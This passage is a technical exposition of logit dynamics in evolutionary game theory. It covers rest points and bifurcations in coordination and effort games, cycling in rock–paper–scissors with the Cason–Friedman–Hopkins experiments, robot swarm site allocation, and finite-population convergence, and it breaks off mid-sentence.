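Gavin and colleagues counted the rest points of every two-strategy game with random matching in one population. Let a be the payoff advantage of strategy 1 when everyone uses strategy 1, and b the advantage of strategy 2 when everyone uses strategy 2. When a share x uses strategy 1, its advantage is (a + b)x − b. The count depends on the signs of a and b:

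- If one strategy is dominant, there is one rest point at every noise level.
- If a and b are both negative, each strategy pays better when others use the opposite one, as in Hawk–Dove. There is again one rest point at every noise level.
- If a and b are both positive, the game is a coordination game. It has three rest points below a threshold noise level and one above it. At the threshold itself there are two if a and b differ, and one if they are equal.

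A two-strategy matching game has at most three rest points, which occur where the line ((a + b)x − b)/η meets the curve log(x/(1 − x)). The curve is concave for x below 1/2 and convex above, so a straight line can meet it at most three times. Games with nonlinear payoffs can have more.

For equally good strategies the threshold is η = a/2. For unequal ones, Gavin and colleagues give it implicitly through the Lambert W function, which solves y·exp(y) = z. The slope condition used above implies that η = (a + b)x(1 − x) where two rest points meet. Since x(1 − x) is at most 1/4, the threshold is at most (a + b)/4, and it equals this limit only if a = b. In the game with payoffs (x_1, 2x_2) the limit is 0.75, far above the actual threshold of 0.321. When two standards are unequal, a population can stay with the worse one only at fairly low noise.

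Gavin and colleagues describe the bifurcation as a pitchfork in all coordination games, but it is a pitchfork only when a = b and a fold otherwise. They also found numerically that, of the three rest points, only the middle one is unstable. This must be so with two strategies, because the flow points inward at both ends of the segment of states and reverses direction at each rest point. It therefore points toward the outer two rest points and away from the middle one.

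### Three standards

Sandholm studies a game with three standards and payoffs F = (x_1, 2x_2, 3x_3). It has seven Nash equilibria. In three of them, everyone uses the same standard. In the other four, the population mixes standards that have equal payoffs: three equilibria mix two standards, and one mixes all three in shares (6/11, 3/11, 2/11).

At low noise there are also seven rest points. At a rest point, the virtual payoff i·x_i − η log x_i is the same for every standard i. It falls as x_i grows to η/i and rises afterwards, so any value above its minimum occurs at two shares. A standard is *rare* if its share is below η/i and *common* if it is above, so three standards allow eight combinations. When η is small, the standards cannot all be rare, because their shares would add up to less than 1. Each of the other seven combinations gives one rest point.

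A rest point with two common standards is unstable. If some players switch from one to the other, the virtual payoff rises for the standard they join and falls for the one they leave, so more players follow. The stable rest points are therefore those with a single common standard.

Raising the noise removes rest points in pairs. These changes occur near η = 0.22, 0.28 and 0.68 in Sandholm's diagrams, and at 0.21, 0.27 and 0.66 in a direct numerical solution.

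| Noise level (Sandholm) | Rest points that meet and vanish | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | the mix of all three standards and the mix of standards 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 0.28 | the stable point near standard 1 and the mix of standards 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 0.68 | the stable point near standard 2 and the mix of standards 2 and 3 | 1 |

Rest points in a triangle of states can be sinks, which attract paths from all directions, sources, which repel them in all directions, or saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that, in all but exceptional cases, the total number of sinks and sources is one more than the number of saddles. At low noise there are three sinks, one source (the mix of all three standards) and three saddles. A saddle must therefore vanish together with a sink or a source.

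As noise rises, standard 1, the worst, is the first to lose its stable rest point, and its users then move to standard 3 rather than standard 2. Suppose everyone uses standard 1 and the noise is just high enough to remove the rest point there. Standards 2 and 3 both start with a share of zero. Whenever x_3 is at least as large as x_2, standard 3 has at least as high a payoff, so revisers choose it at least as often. Standard 2 can therefore never overtake standard 3. A population that starts on standard 2 stays there until η reaches about 0.66.

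After the last pair of rest points vanishes, most of the population still uses the best standard. Its share is 85 percent at η = 1 but falls to 39 percent at η = 3 and approaches one third as the noise grows without limit.

### Two theorems for all games

Two theorems by Cianfanelli and Como extend the low-noise and high-noise parts of this pattern to every population game with smooth payoffs. The first is that, for each strict Nash equilibrium, a stable logit equilibrium exists nearby whenever the noise is below some level. This logit equilibrium follows a smooth curve to the Nash equilibrium as η falls to zero.

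A rest point exists near each strict equilibrium because revisers there choose each inferior strategy with probability at most exp(−δ/η), where δ is the smallest payoff gap. The same bound makes the rest point stable. When the state changes slightly, these probabilities change by order exp(−δ/η)/η times the change in the state. Since this factor goes to zero as η does, the target L(x) is almost constant near the equilibrium, and small displacements shrink almost like exp(−t).

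According to the second theorem, every game has a globally asymptotically stable logit equilibrium once the noise is high enough, and all paths approach it exponentially. Their proof uses a contraction argument like the one for drivers on parallel roads. A version with ordinary distance also gives a simple bound on the noise. Suppose that the payoffs at any two states differ by at most M times the distance between the states. In a single population of size 1, the logit responses then differ by at most M/(2η) times that distance, since no small change in payoffs can move the choice probabilities by more than 1/(2η) times its own size. If D is the distance between two paths,

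dD/dt ≤ (M/(2η) − 1)·D.

All paths therefore converge to a single rest point whenever η exceeds M/2. With two equally good standards, M = 1, so the bound equals the threshold of 1/2. Cianfanelli and Como mention another proof, based on passivity, that requires η to exceed M.

Any game with at least two strict Nash equilibria has several rest points at low noise and only one at high noise, so it must have a bifurcation in between. Neither theorem covers these intermediate noise levels, where rest points can disappear one pair at a time, as with the three standards, and where some games have cycles.

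The state that becomes globally stable may also be far from an even split. The theorem guarantees an approximately even split only as η grows very large. With payoffs (x_1, 2x_2), 99.8 percent of the population uses standard 2 when η is just above the threshold.

### Robots choosing sites

Engineers have used these bifurcations to make robots commit to tasks. *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva, 2026) simulates underwater vehicles that must divide themselves among survey sites without a central controller. Each robot has a preference for each site and updates these preferences using a logit function of their current values. For a single robot without outside influences, the rest points are those of the coordination game F = (x_1, …, x_n), where x_i now measures the robot's preference for site i. Stronger feedback has the same effect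 as lower noise.

The undecided state, with equal preferences for all n sites, loses stability when the equivalent noise level η falls below 1/n. With two sites, this is the pitchfork at η = 1/2. If one site is closer, the pitchfork becomes a fold and the robot tends to choose that site. With three equally distant sites, states in which the robot is committed to one site exist below η ≈ 0.364, while the undecided state remains stable down to η = 1/3. An undecided robot whose feedback slowly strengthens therefore commits when η falls to 1/3, but if the feedback then weakens, it stays committed until η rises to about 0.364.

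The robots also respond to one another's preferences. In simulations with ten robots and ten sites, Thota and colleagues varied the strength of this influence with one parameter. The robots each went to a different site when they strongly avoided one another's choices, and all gathered at one site when they strongly favoured them. In three trials under more realistic conditions, with limited communication range, all ten vehicles reached different sites. The total distance from their starting points to their sites was 4.5 to 16 percent longer than under the best assignment.

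### Effort levels that reinforce one another

With two standards, higher noise removes the worse of the two stable outcomes. It can also remove the better one. Suppose that people choose an effort level of 1, 2 or 3 and that effort is worth more when others work harder. A simple case of a model in Sandholm's book has payoffs

F_i = i·a − c_i,

where a is the average effort in the population and the costs c_i are 0, 1.5 and 4.

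| Everyone's effort | Payoff to effort 1 | Payoff to effort 2 | Payoff to effort 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Each of these three states is a strict Nash equilibrium, and the one with the highest effort has the highest payoff. At η = 0.2, the dynamics have stable rest points at average efforts of 1.15, 2 and 2.85, separated by unstable ones at 1.48 and 2.52. At η ≈ 0.235, the lowest and highest stable points each merge with an unstable one and vanish. Above this noise level, every population converges to an average effort of 2, even if everyone starts at 3.

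The effort game is supermodular, which means that its strategies are ordered and the payoff to each strategy i + 1 relative to strategy i never falls when others move to higher strategies. Here the advantage of i + 1 over i is a − (c_{i+1} − c_i), which rises with average effort. Price competition is also supermodular if customers respond to a firm's higher price by switching to its rivals, and so are arms races in which falling further behind is increasingly harmful.

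Every coordination game with two strategies is supermodular, but the game with three standards is not, because when people move from standard 1 to standard 2, the payoff of standard 3 falls relative to that of standard 2. Convergence in that game follows from its potential rather than from supermodularity.

### Paths that keep their order

Economists compare whole populations using stochastic dominance. State y dominates state x if, for every level i, the share of players using strategies above i is at least as large at y as at x. For example, a population with shares (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) at efforts 1, 2 and 3 dominates one with shares (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Some states cannot be ranked, such as one where everyone chooses effort 2 and one where half choose 1 and half choose 3.

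In a supermodular game, the logit dynamic preserves this order. If y dominates x, the payoff advantage of each strategy i + 1 over strategy i is at least as large at y as at x. The odds of choosing i + 1 over i are exp(advantage/η), so they are also at least as high at y, and therefore L(y) dominates L(x).

Suppose two paths start at y and x. Let U_i be the share of players on a path who use strategies above i. U_i changes at a rate equal to the inflow, which is the probability that a reviser chooses a strategy above i, minus the outflow, which is U_i itself. If U_i became equal on the two paths, the outflows would be equal and the inflow on the path from y would be at least as large. The path from x therefore cannot overtake the path from y at any level.

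The path that starts with everyone at the lowest strategy always rises. Every later state dominates the starting state, and because the dynamic preserves order, the state at time t + s dominates the state at time t for any s > 0. Because the path only rises, it converges, and its limit is the lowest rest point. Likewise, the path from the highest strategy falls to the highest rest point. Every other path stays between these two, so if they have the same limit, the population converges there from any starting state.

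Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that when there are several rest points, almost every path converges to one of them. The starting states of these paths form an open set with full measure, so a randomly chosen starting state belongs to it with probability 1. The theorem requires smooth payoffs and a mild condition called irreducibility, which ensures that the effects of a shift in strategies spread to all populations. The proof relies on Morris Hirsch and Hal Smith's theory of cooperative differential equations, in which an increase in one variable (here, one of the shares U_i) never slows the growth of another.

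That theory applies only to smooth equations, so it does not cover the best response dynamic, which has no noise. For that dynamic, Sandholm proves convergence only for a narrower class of two-player games with diminishing returns to higher strategies, and only for paths on which the best response changes in a sufficiently regular way.

### Starting points that never settle

An example from Sandholm shows why the theorem includes the words "almost every". Several populations, each with two strategies, form a ring. Members of a population earn 1 if they match the choice of someone from the next population and 0 otherwise. The game is supermodular. Below η = 1/2 it has three rest points: two stable ones at which all populations favour the same strategy, and an unstable one at which all are evenly split.

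Suppose six populations are arranged in a ring and each responds to the next. In populations 1 to 3, 80 percent start on strategy A, and in populations 4 to 6, 80 percent start on strategy B. The share playing A in each population then equals the share playing B in the population opposite, and the symmetry of the game preserves this equality. The six populations can therefore never all settle on the same strategy. Population 3 responds to population 4 and moves toward B, while population 6 responds to population 1 and moves toward A, so the borders between the A and B groups move around the ring.

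Whether this continues forever depends on the noise. With n populations, small disturbances of the even split that have one such wave round the ring grow at a rate of

cos(2π/n)/(2η) − 1.

With six populations, the wave grows when η is below 1/4, and the borders then travel forever. At higher noise the wave dies out. With five populations the threshold is about 0.155. With four or fewer, such a wave never grows, because the cosine is not positive.

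These starting states lie on a surface that separates the states leading to agreement on A from those leading to agreement on B. If one population starts with slightly more than 80 percent on A and the others start as before, the whole ring ends up favouring A. No state on the surface dominates another, so the order of paths does not determine how they move along the surface.

### Why the proof needs random shocks

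The proof for supermodular games, unlike those for potential and contractive games, does not work for every cost function. It requires that when a strategy's payoff rises, the probability of every other strategy falls. Random shocks guarantee this, since raising one strategy's payoff can only make players switch to it from the others.

A general cost function can make two strategies complements. Suppose players in the effort game face the usual entropy cost plus a large penalty proportional to (y_1 − y_3)², where y_i is the probability of choosing effort i. They then choose efforts 1 and 3 with nearly equal probability, so if the payoff to effort 3 rises, they choose both more often. In a supermodular game, others' higher effort may raise only the payoff to effort 3. More revisers then choose effort 1, the lowest, and the dynamic no longer preserves stochastic dominance. Entropy alone cannot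 have this effect, because it produces the same choices as Gumbel shocks.

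## Rock–paper–scissors that cycles, in theory and in the laboratory

In zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, every path of the logit dynamic spirals in to the centre. This can change if losing costs more than winning gains. Let a win pay w and a loss −l, with l greater than w, and let a draw pay 0:

F_R = w x_S − l x_P, F_P = w x_R − l x_S, F_S = w x_P − l x_R.

All three payoffs are still equal at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so this state is a Nash equilibrium and also a logit equilibrium at every noise level η. Whether a population converges to it depends on η.

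### The noise needed for stability

Move the state from the centre by a small displacement z, whose components sum to zero. With A as the payoff matrix, payoffs change by Az, and these changes also sum to zero. Near uniform choice, the logit formula converts a payoff change into a change in probability by multiplying it by 1/(3η), so

dz/dt ≈ Az/(3η) − z.

From z · Az = (l − w)/2 · Σ z_i², it follows that Az has a component of (l − w)/2 times z, which points straight out from the centre. The rest of Az is at right angles to z and only rotates the state. The distance ρ from the centre therefore changes at the rate

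dρ/dt ≈ ((l − w)/(6η) − 1)·ρ.

The centre is stable if η is above (l − w)/6 and unstable if η is below it. Meanwhile the state turns around the centre at √3(l + w)/(6η) radians per unit of time. (The two eigenvalues are the growth rate plus or minus i times this speed.)

The outward push arises because a draw is better than an even chance of winning or losing, which makes it attractive to do what others do. More noise (a higher η) weakens this push but not the pull back to the centre. With w = 1 and l = 2, the threshold is η = 1/6. At η = 0.2 a small displacement from the centre shrinks like exp(−t/6), and at η = 0.1 it grows like exp(2t/3).

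In Cianfanelli and Como's version, the payoff is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and γ for a draw. Subtracting γ from every payoff doesn't affect anyone's choice and gives w = 1 − γ and l = 1 + γ, so the threshold is γ/3.

### The birth of a cycle

When η falls below the threshold, paths that start near the centre spiral outward, but they cannot grow without limit because choice probabilities respond less and less to ever larger payoff differences. Expanding the logit response to third order and averaging over a turn gives

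dρ/dt ≈ ((l − w)/(6η) − 1)·ρ − cρ³, with c = (3/4)·(1 + 3(l + w)²/(l − w)²).

Since c is positive, the growth stops at a radius of √(((l − w)/(6η) − 1)/c). Paths inside this radius move out and paths outside it move in, so the population settles into a stable cycle. As η falls below the threshold, the cycle's radius grows from zero like the square root of the distance from the threshold. This is a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, in which a rest point loses stability and a small stable cycle takes its place. With w = 1, l = 2 and η = 0.15, each strategy's share swings between about 27 and 39 percent, and one full cycle takes a little over one unit of time.

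This approximation holds only near the threshold. Further below it, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem is useful. Under this theorem, a path that stays within a bounded region of a plane and away from all rest points must approach a closed loop. The states form a triangle, so if the centre is the only rest point and is unstable, every other path ends up cycling.

Hommes and Ochea (2012), in *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, showed that stable cycles of this kind occur generically under the logit dynamic, even with only three strategies. The replicator dynamic cannot produce them with three strategies. In this game, log(x_R x_P x_S) changes under the replicator dynamic at the rate −(3/2)(l − w)ρ². If l exceeds w, the product of the shares falls everywhere except at the centre, and the population spirals out to the edge of the triangle. If l equals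 w, every path is a closed loop. No values of l and w produce a loop that attracts nearby paths.

Hommes and Ochea also found fold bifurcations, in which two rest points with all strategies in use appear or vanish together. These bifurcations cannot occur under the replicator dynamic either. Its rest points of this kind are the states where all strategies earn the same payoff, and under random matching these states solve a system of linear equations, which has no solution, one solution or a continuum.

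With three strategies, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem also excludes chaos. A fourth strategy adds a dimension, and the working paper *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (Hommes and Ochea, 2010) reports chaos in a four-strategy game under a "weighted" version of the logit dynamic. The chaos arises through period doubling. As a parameter changes, a cycle that repeats after one lap becomes one that repeats after two laps, then four, and so on until the path never repeats. *Essays on nonlinear evolutionary game dynamics* (Ochea, 2010) suggests that under logit choice such behaviour "may be the rule rather than the exception". That is hard to reconcile with the large classes of games (potential, contractive, monotone separable) in which every path converges or cycles are impossible.

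### A game with rest, cycles and strict equilibria

Cianfanelli and Como simulated their version of the game at γ = 2, where the threshold is 2/3. At η = 1 all paths went to the centre, and at η = 0.5 they approached a cycle, as the formula predicts. But at η = 0.2 the population converged to a state where nearly everyone used the same strategy, and the starting state determined which one.

The linear calculation correctly shows that the centre is unstable at η = 0.2, but it does not describe behaviour far from the centre. With γ = 2, a draw has a higher payoff than a win, so each corner of the triangle is a strict Nash equilibrium with a stable logit equilibrium nearby when noise is low. Solving the rest-point equations numerically shows that these extra equilibria exist only below η ≈ 0.28. As noise falls toward this value, a cycling population spends more time near each corner, because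 inflow and outflow almost balance there. Below this value, the population settles near the first corner it reaches.

If γ is between 0 and 1, a win still has a higher payoff than a draw, the game has no strict equilibria, and the cycle persists at arbitrarily low noise.

### The Shapley triangle

As η goes to zero, the cycle approaches a triangle that one can calculate from the best response dynamic, in which all revising players choose Rock for a time, then Paper, then Scissors.

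By symmetry each phase lasts equally long. Let q be the factor by which an abandoned strategy's share shrinks during one phase. At the moment when revisers give up Rock for Paper, they abandoned Scissors one phase ago and Paper two phases ago, so the shares of Rock, Scissors and Paper are in the proportions 1 : q : q². Rock and Paper must have equal payoffs at this moment, which means that

wq − lq² = w − lq, or (1 − q)(w − lq) = 0.

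The solution q = 1 is the centre, and the other solution, q = w/l, gives the cycle. With w = 1 and l = 2, the cycle turns at the state with 4/7 Rock, 2/7 Scissors and 1/7 Paper, and at the two rotations of that state. Each side of the triangle takes log 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time, so a lap takes 2.08, compared with 1.21 for the tiny cycle at the bifurcation. As w approaches l, the triangle shrinks to the centre, which is where the dynamics converge in the zero-sum game.

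At low noise, when logit choice is nearly best response, the logit cycle follows the sides of the triangle but rounds its corners. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins confirmed this numerically in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013) for an asymmetric version of the game, where the cycle widened toward the triangle as noise fell.

The triangle is named after Lloyd Shapley, who showed in 1964 that fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's past choices, need not converge to Nash equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that his 3 × 3 example ended a widespread belief that learning was the natural justification for Nash equilibrium.

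In the game with w = 1 and l = 2, the logit equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium at every noise level, but below η = 1/6 almost no population reaches it. Reducing the noise can therefore take the population further from Nash equilibrium. It settles exactly there at η = 0.2 but travels round a wide triangle at η = 0.01. Solving x = L(x) finds the equilibrium but does not show whether the population converges to it.

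### Averages over a cycle

Averaging the data over time would not reveal the cycling either. After a full cycle the state returns to where it began, so the average velocity L(x) − x over the cycle is zero and the average of x equals the average of L(x). In the symmetric game both averages are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

In asymmetric games, average play over a cycle usually differs from the Nash equilibrium. Under the best response dynamic, each strategy's average share equals the fraction of the cycle during which it is the best response. In *Learning in games with unstable equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) proposed this average, which they called the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP), as a prediction of average play when the Nash equilibrium is unstable. They showed that average play often converges when players respond noisily and give more weight to recent experience.

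Cycling also raises the average payoff, which in the symmetric game is −(l − w)/3 + (l − w)ρ²/2. This is lowest at the Nash equilibrium and rises with the distance ρ from it. Players who bunch together on one strategy draw more often, and draws are better than an equal mix of wins and losses.

### Early experiments without visible cycles

In an earlier experiment, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (*Testing the TASP*, 2010) added a fourth strategy, called Dumb, to two versions of rock–paper–scissors. The Nash equilibrium gives Dumb a weight of one half in both versions. In the unstable version, the TASP gives it no weight, because Dumb is never a best response along the cycle that the TASP averages. Subjects in groups of 12 played in random pairs for 80 or more periods. They used Dumb less in the unstable game, and play there was furthest from Nash when payoffs were high. The logit dynamic would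 suggest the same effect of payoffs, since scaling them up is equivalent to lowering η. But the data were noisy, the TASP did only slightly better than Nash in the most favourable condition, and no cycles were visible.

In a study summarised by Cason and colleagues, Moshe Hoffman, Sigrid Suetens, Martin Nowak and Uri Gneezy set the loss at 1 and the win at 0.1, 1 or 3. Subjects in groups of eight each played against all the others for 100 periods. Their average distance from the Nash equilibrium was about what random sampling alone would produce, except when the win was 0.1. That is also the only one of the three games whose centre can be unstable under the logit dynamic. Again there was no evidence of cycles.

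### The continuous-time experiment

Cason and colleagues suspected that earlier designs had hidden the cycles, so they built software in which subjects could change strategy at any moment. Each subject saw a triangular heat map of the current payoff to every possible mixture and clicked on the mixture they wanted. The strategies had the neutral labels A, B and C. The table shows the payoffs in an unstable game, U_a, and a stable one, S. In both, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

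| Game | Own strategy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U_a | A | 60 | 0 | 66 |
| U_a | B | 72 | 60 | 30 |
| U_a | C | 0 | 72 | 60 |
| S | A | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| S | B | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| S | C | 24 | 96 | 36 |

Both games have a single Nash equilibrium, (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), with a payoff of 48. Relative to a draw, wins in U_a add 12, 12 and 6 to the payoff, and losses subtract 60, 60 and 30. In S, wins add 60, 60 and 30, and losses subtract 12, 12 and 6. A third game, U_b, is U_a with A and B exchanged, which reverses the direction of the predicted cycle.

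Evaluated at the Nash equilibrium, the growth rate of a small displacement is 6/η − 1 in U_a and −6/η − 1 in S. S is contractive, so its logit equilibrium attracts every path at every noise level. In U_a, the logit equilibrium lies slightly away from the Nash equilibrium, which moves the stability threshold from η = 6 to about 5.6. At η = 5, a reviser picks a strategy about one seventh as often as one whose payoff is 10 higher.

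The Shapley triangle of U_a has corners at (0.694, 0.028, 0.278), (0.156, 0.781, 0.063) and (0.018, 0.089, 0.893). One circuit of the triangle takes 4.83 units of time, during which A is the best response for 1.17, B for 1.49 and C for 2.16. Dividing these times by 4.83 gives the TASP of (0.24, 0.31, 0.45), with an average payoff of 51.1.

Subjects played in groups of eight, in periods of three minutes. Each of the 11 sessions had five blocks of five periods, and the game and the rules for changing strategy varied between blocks:

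- **Slow:** the subject's mixture moved steadily toward the point clicked and needed 10 seconds to go from one corner to another.
- **Instant:** the mixture jumped to the point clicked.
- **Discrete mixed:** each period had 20 rounds of nine seconds, and everyone's choice of mixture took effect at the end of the round.
- **Discrete pure:** as before, but without mixtures.

U_b appeared only with slow adjustment. Six different sessions supplied data for each of the nine combinations.

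To measure rotation, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the Nash equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the population crossed it in each direction. The rotation index is the difference between counter-clockwise and clockwise crossings divided by their sum, so it is 1 if all crossings are counter-clockwise and −1 if all are clockwise. The distance in the table is the mean squared distance from the Nash equilibrium.

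| Game and treatment | Average shares of A, B, C | Average payoff | Squared distance | Rotation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, slow | 0.236, 0.265, 0.500 | 48.03 | 0.014 | 0.86 |
| S, instant | 0.226, 0.269, 0.504 | 47.59 | 0.039 | 0.64 |
| S, discrete mixed | 0.242, 0.294, 0.464 | 47.95 | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| S, discrete pure | 0.247, 0.320, 0.433 | 47.57 | 0.093 | −0.04 |
| U_a, slow | 0.228, 0.281, 0.491 | 49.08 | 0.044 | 1.00 |
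| U_a, instant | 0.247, 0.318, 0.435 | 49.82 | 0.112 | 0.89 |
| U_a, discrete mixed | 0.225, 0.342, 0.433 | 49.70 | 0.089 | 0.78 |
| U_a, discrete pure | 0.205, 0.337, 0.458 | 50.71 | 0.129 | 0.68 |
| U_b, slow | 0.303, 0.240, 0.457 | 48.81 | 0.048 | −0.94 |

As the theory predicts, groups with slow adjustment cycled about ten times per period, counter-clockwise in U_a and clockwise in U_b. Also as predicted, the population stayed further from the Nash equilibrium in U_a than in S under every set of rules, and subjects earned more in U_a.

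In the discrete pure treatment, if eight people independently chose pure strategies with the Nash probabilities, the expected squared distance from the Nash equilibrium would be 0.078 from chance alone. Most of the squared distance of 0.093 in S may therefore be sampling error.

### Cycles that should have died out

Surprisingly, the subjects kept circling in S, even though the logit dynamic converges in this game at any noise level. Their cycles usually shrank over the five periods of a block and then levelled off about 0.1 away from the Nash equilibrium.

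Cason and colleagues offer an explanation based on the size of each adjustment. In the differential equation, the population moves a little and then responds to the new payoffs. If a fraction σ of the population instead revises at once, the next state is (1 − σ)x + σL(x). Everyone in this group responds to payoffs that their own move is about to change, so the population overshoots. In S at η = 5, the logit equilibrium is stable only if σ is below 0.3. At η = 2 the limit is about 0.1, because sharper responses overshoot further. In simulations with larger steps, cycles persisted in S but stayed smaller than in U_a.

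This fits the order of the treatments. Steps should be smallest with slow adjustment and largest in the discrete pure treatment, and the distances in S rise in that order. In U_a only the instant treatment is out of order. But Cason and colleagues worked out this part of the theory after they had the data, so the match is not an independent test. Chance may also have kept the cycles going, as each random choice in a group of eight pushes the state off the equilibrium and the payoffs then move it around the equilibrium. In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) compared such play with a discrete-time logit model, counting net rotations in twelve groups playing the ordinary game. After 300 rounds one group had completed about 25 turns in the expected direction, while another had made five in the opposite direction. In their model average behaviour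 converges to the centre, yet some sequences of states remain more common than the same sequences in reverse.

Cason and colleagues found no significant rotation in the discrete treatments of S, but this result is disputed. In *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) argue that the counting procedure contained two mathematical mistakes. After correcting them and placing the counting line at positions throughout the triangle, they found significant cycles in every discrete treatment.

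### Nash, logit equilibrium or TASP?

Cason and colleagues rejected the Nash equilibrium as a description of average play in all nine combinations. They rejected the TASP in only two of the five combinations with unstable games, and they conclude that it predicts better than Nash.

The TASP's advantage over the Nash equilibrium is not uniform. With slow adjustment in U_a, the average is closer to the Nash equilibrium (0.039 away) than to the TASP (0.053). But in U_b, which is the same game with two labels exchanged, the average is closer to the TASP (0.011) than to the Nash equilibrium (0.069).

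The logit equilibrium is a third candidate, which they did not test against the averages. Solving x = L(x) for the two games gives:

| Game | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| U_a | 0.216, 0.281, 0.503 | 0.200, 0.326, 0.474 |
| S | 0.241, 0.285, 0.474 | 0.245, 0.310, 0.446 |

In the stable game S, noise moves the equilibrium toward B and away from C, and subjects in the discrete treatments also played B more and C less than in the Nash equilibrium. Their averages are within 0.02 of the logit equilibrium at η = 5 (mixed) and η = 10 (pure), but 0.06 and 0.10 from the Nash equilibrium. Some of their apparent departure from equilibrium may therefore be the shift that noise causes. However, choosing η separately for each treatment makes a good fit easier.

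In U_a, the logit equilibrium and the TASP both have more of B than the Nash equilibrium, so a shift towards B does not distinguish between them. With slow adjustment, the logit equilibrium at η = 5 is 0.017 from the observed average, and in the discrete pure treatment the logit equilibrium at η = 10 also fits better than the TASP. With instant adjustment, the TASP is within 0.017 of the average, and the logit equilibria at both values of η are more than 0.06 away. Below η ≈ 5.6, however, the logit dynamic predicts that the population will circle the logit equilibrium rather than settle there. The appropriate comparison would be with the average over the logit cycle at an estimated η, but Cason and colleagues did not estimate η.

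### Other models that cycle

The size of the cycles helps distinguish between some models. The replicator dynamic predicts that cycles in U_a and U_b grow until they reach the edge of the triangle, and the best response dynamic predicts the Shapley triangle, with a mean squared distance of 0.187. All the observed cycles were significantly smaller. Cason and colleagues consider noisy best responses a better explanation, and the logit cycles they computed at η = 5 and η = 2 are about the right size.

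The order and speed of the cycles are less informative. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove, for games with any number of players, that a repeating sequence of pure strategies is stable under the best response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic. Under the logit dynamic, small displacements rotate at 9√3/η in both U_a and S, so the predicted frequencies are similar, and the experiment found no significant difference. The two games also share a rotation speed under the replicator dynamic, 9√3.

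Other models can produce stable cycles of intermediate size too:

- Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, add mutation from one strategy to another to the replicator dynamic. A supercritical Hopf bifurcation creates a stable cycle, which expands to the edge of the triangle as the mutation rate goes to zero.
- *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) adds random variation to the payoffs themselves. Without it the bifurcation in rock–paper–scissors is degenerate and there is no isolated cycle, but any amount of it makes the bifurcation supercritical.
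- In a model by Burridge (2015), in *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, players estimate what others do from their last m encounters, and stable cycles appear at a critical length of memory.
- Gaivão and Peixe (2019), in *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics*, study exact best responses in discrete steps and prove that every path approaches one of finitely many periodic orbits.

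Memory is an unlikely cause in this experiment, because the screen showed subjects the current state of the population. The experiment was not designed to distinguish the other mechanisms from one another, or logit choice from other forms of noisy best response. Even the slow treatment differs from the logit dynamic, because the software moved each mixture at a constant speed, while the logit dynamic slows down as the state nears its target.

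Varying the stakes would help distinguish the two dynamics. Under the logit dynamic with η fixed, multiplying all payoffs by a large number should widen the cycles of U_a toward the Shapley triangle but not beyond it. Under the replicator dynamic with mutation, higher payoffs make mutation relatively less important, so the cycles should keep growing toward the edge of the simplex.

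## Finite populations and small samples of opponents

The logit dynamic treats the population as infinite and assumes that every reviser knows the current payoffs. Both simplifications matter most when the dynamic has several stable rest points. In the earlier example of two technical standards, now numbered so that standard 1 is the better one, the payoff matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). When a share x of the population uses standard 1, its payoff advantage is therefore 3x − 1. At η = 0.2, the dynamic has two stable rest points, one where 0.75 percent of the population uses standard 1 and one where almost 100 percent does, and an unstable rest point at 26.5 percent.

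### A population of N players

With N players who each revise about once per unit of time, the share x moves in steps of 1/N. It rises at rate N(1 − x)L_1(x), because each rise requires a user of standard 2 to revise and choose standard 1, and it falls at rate N·x·L_2(x). The average movement follows the logit dynamic, and the random part over one unit of time is of order 1/√N. With 1,000 players and η = 0.2, an average of about 7.5 players use standard 1 near the lower rest point, with a standard deviation of about 3.

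Hofbauer and Sandholm prove two convergence theorems for this process. In the medium run, the population approaches a set of rest points and stays nearby for a long but finite time. More exactly, for any neighbourhood of the set there is a time T_0 such that, for every later time T, the probability that the population stays inside the neighbourhood from T_0 to T approaches 1 as N grows. The proof combines the convergence results for the differential equation with Thomas Kurtz's law of large numbers for random processes, which implies that a large population is likely to stay close to the equation's path up to time T.

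The time T must be fixed before N grows. In a population of fixed size, an unlikely run of choices can lead from any state to any other, so the process eventually leaves every neighbourhood. The long-run theorem therefore concerns the stationary distribution, which gives the probability of each state after a very long time and the fraction of time the population spends there, wherever it started. As N grows, nearly all of this probability lies close to the set in the last column of the table.

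| Class of game | Medium run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Contractive | the single rest point, from every starting state | the single rest point |
| Potential | a connected set of rest points, from every starting state | the stable rest points, if the game has finitely many rest points |
| Supermodular and irreducible | a rest point, from almost every starting state | the stable rest points |

The medium-run result does not exclude unstable rest points. A very large population that starts at exactly 26.5 percent will probably still be close to that state at any fixed later time. Random events eventually dislodge it, but they also dislodge populations from stable rest points, so the long-run theorem allows departures as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

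### Why the long run favours one standard

The example is both a potential game and a supermodular game, so its stationary distribution concentrates on the two stable rest points. The theorem does not give the weight on each. With two strategies, one can calculate it directly. In the stationary distribution μ, the population must move from x to x + 1/N as often as it moves back, which for large N gives

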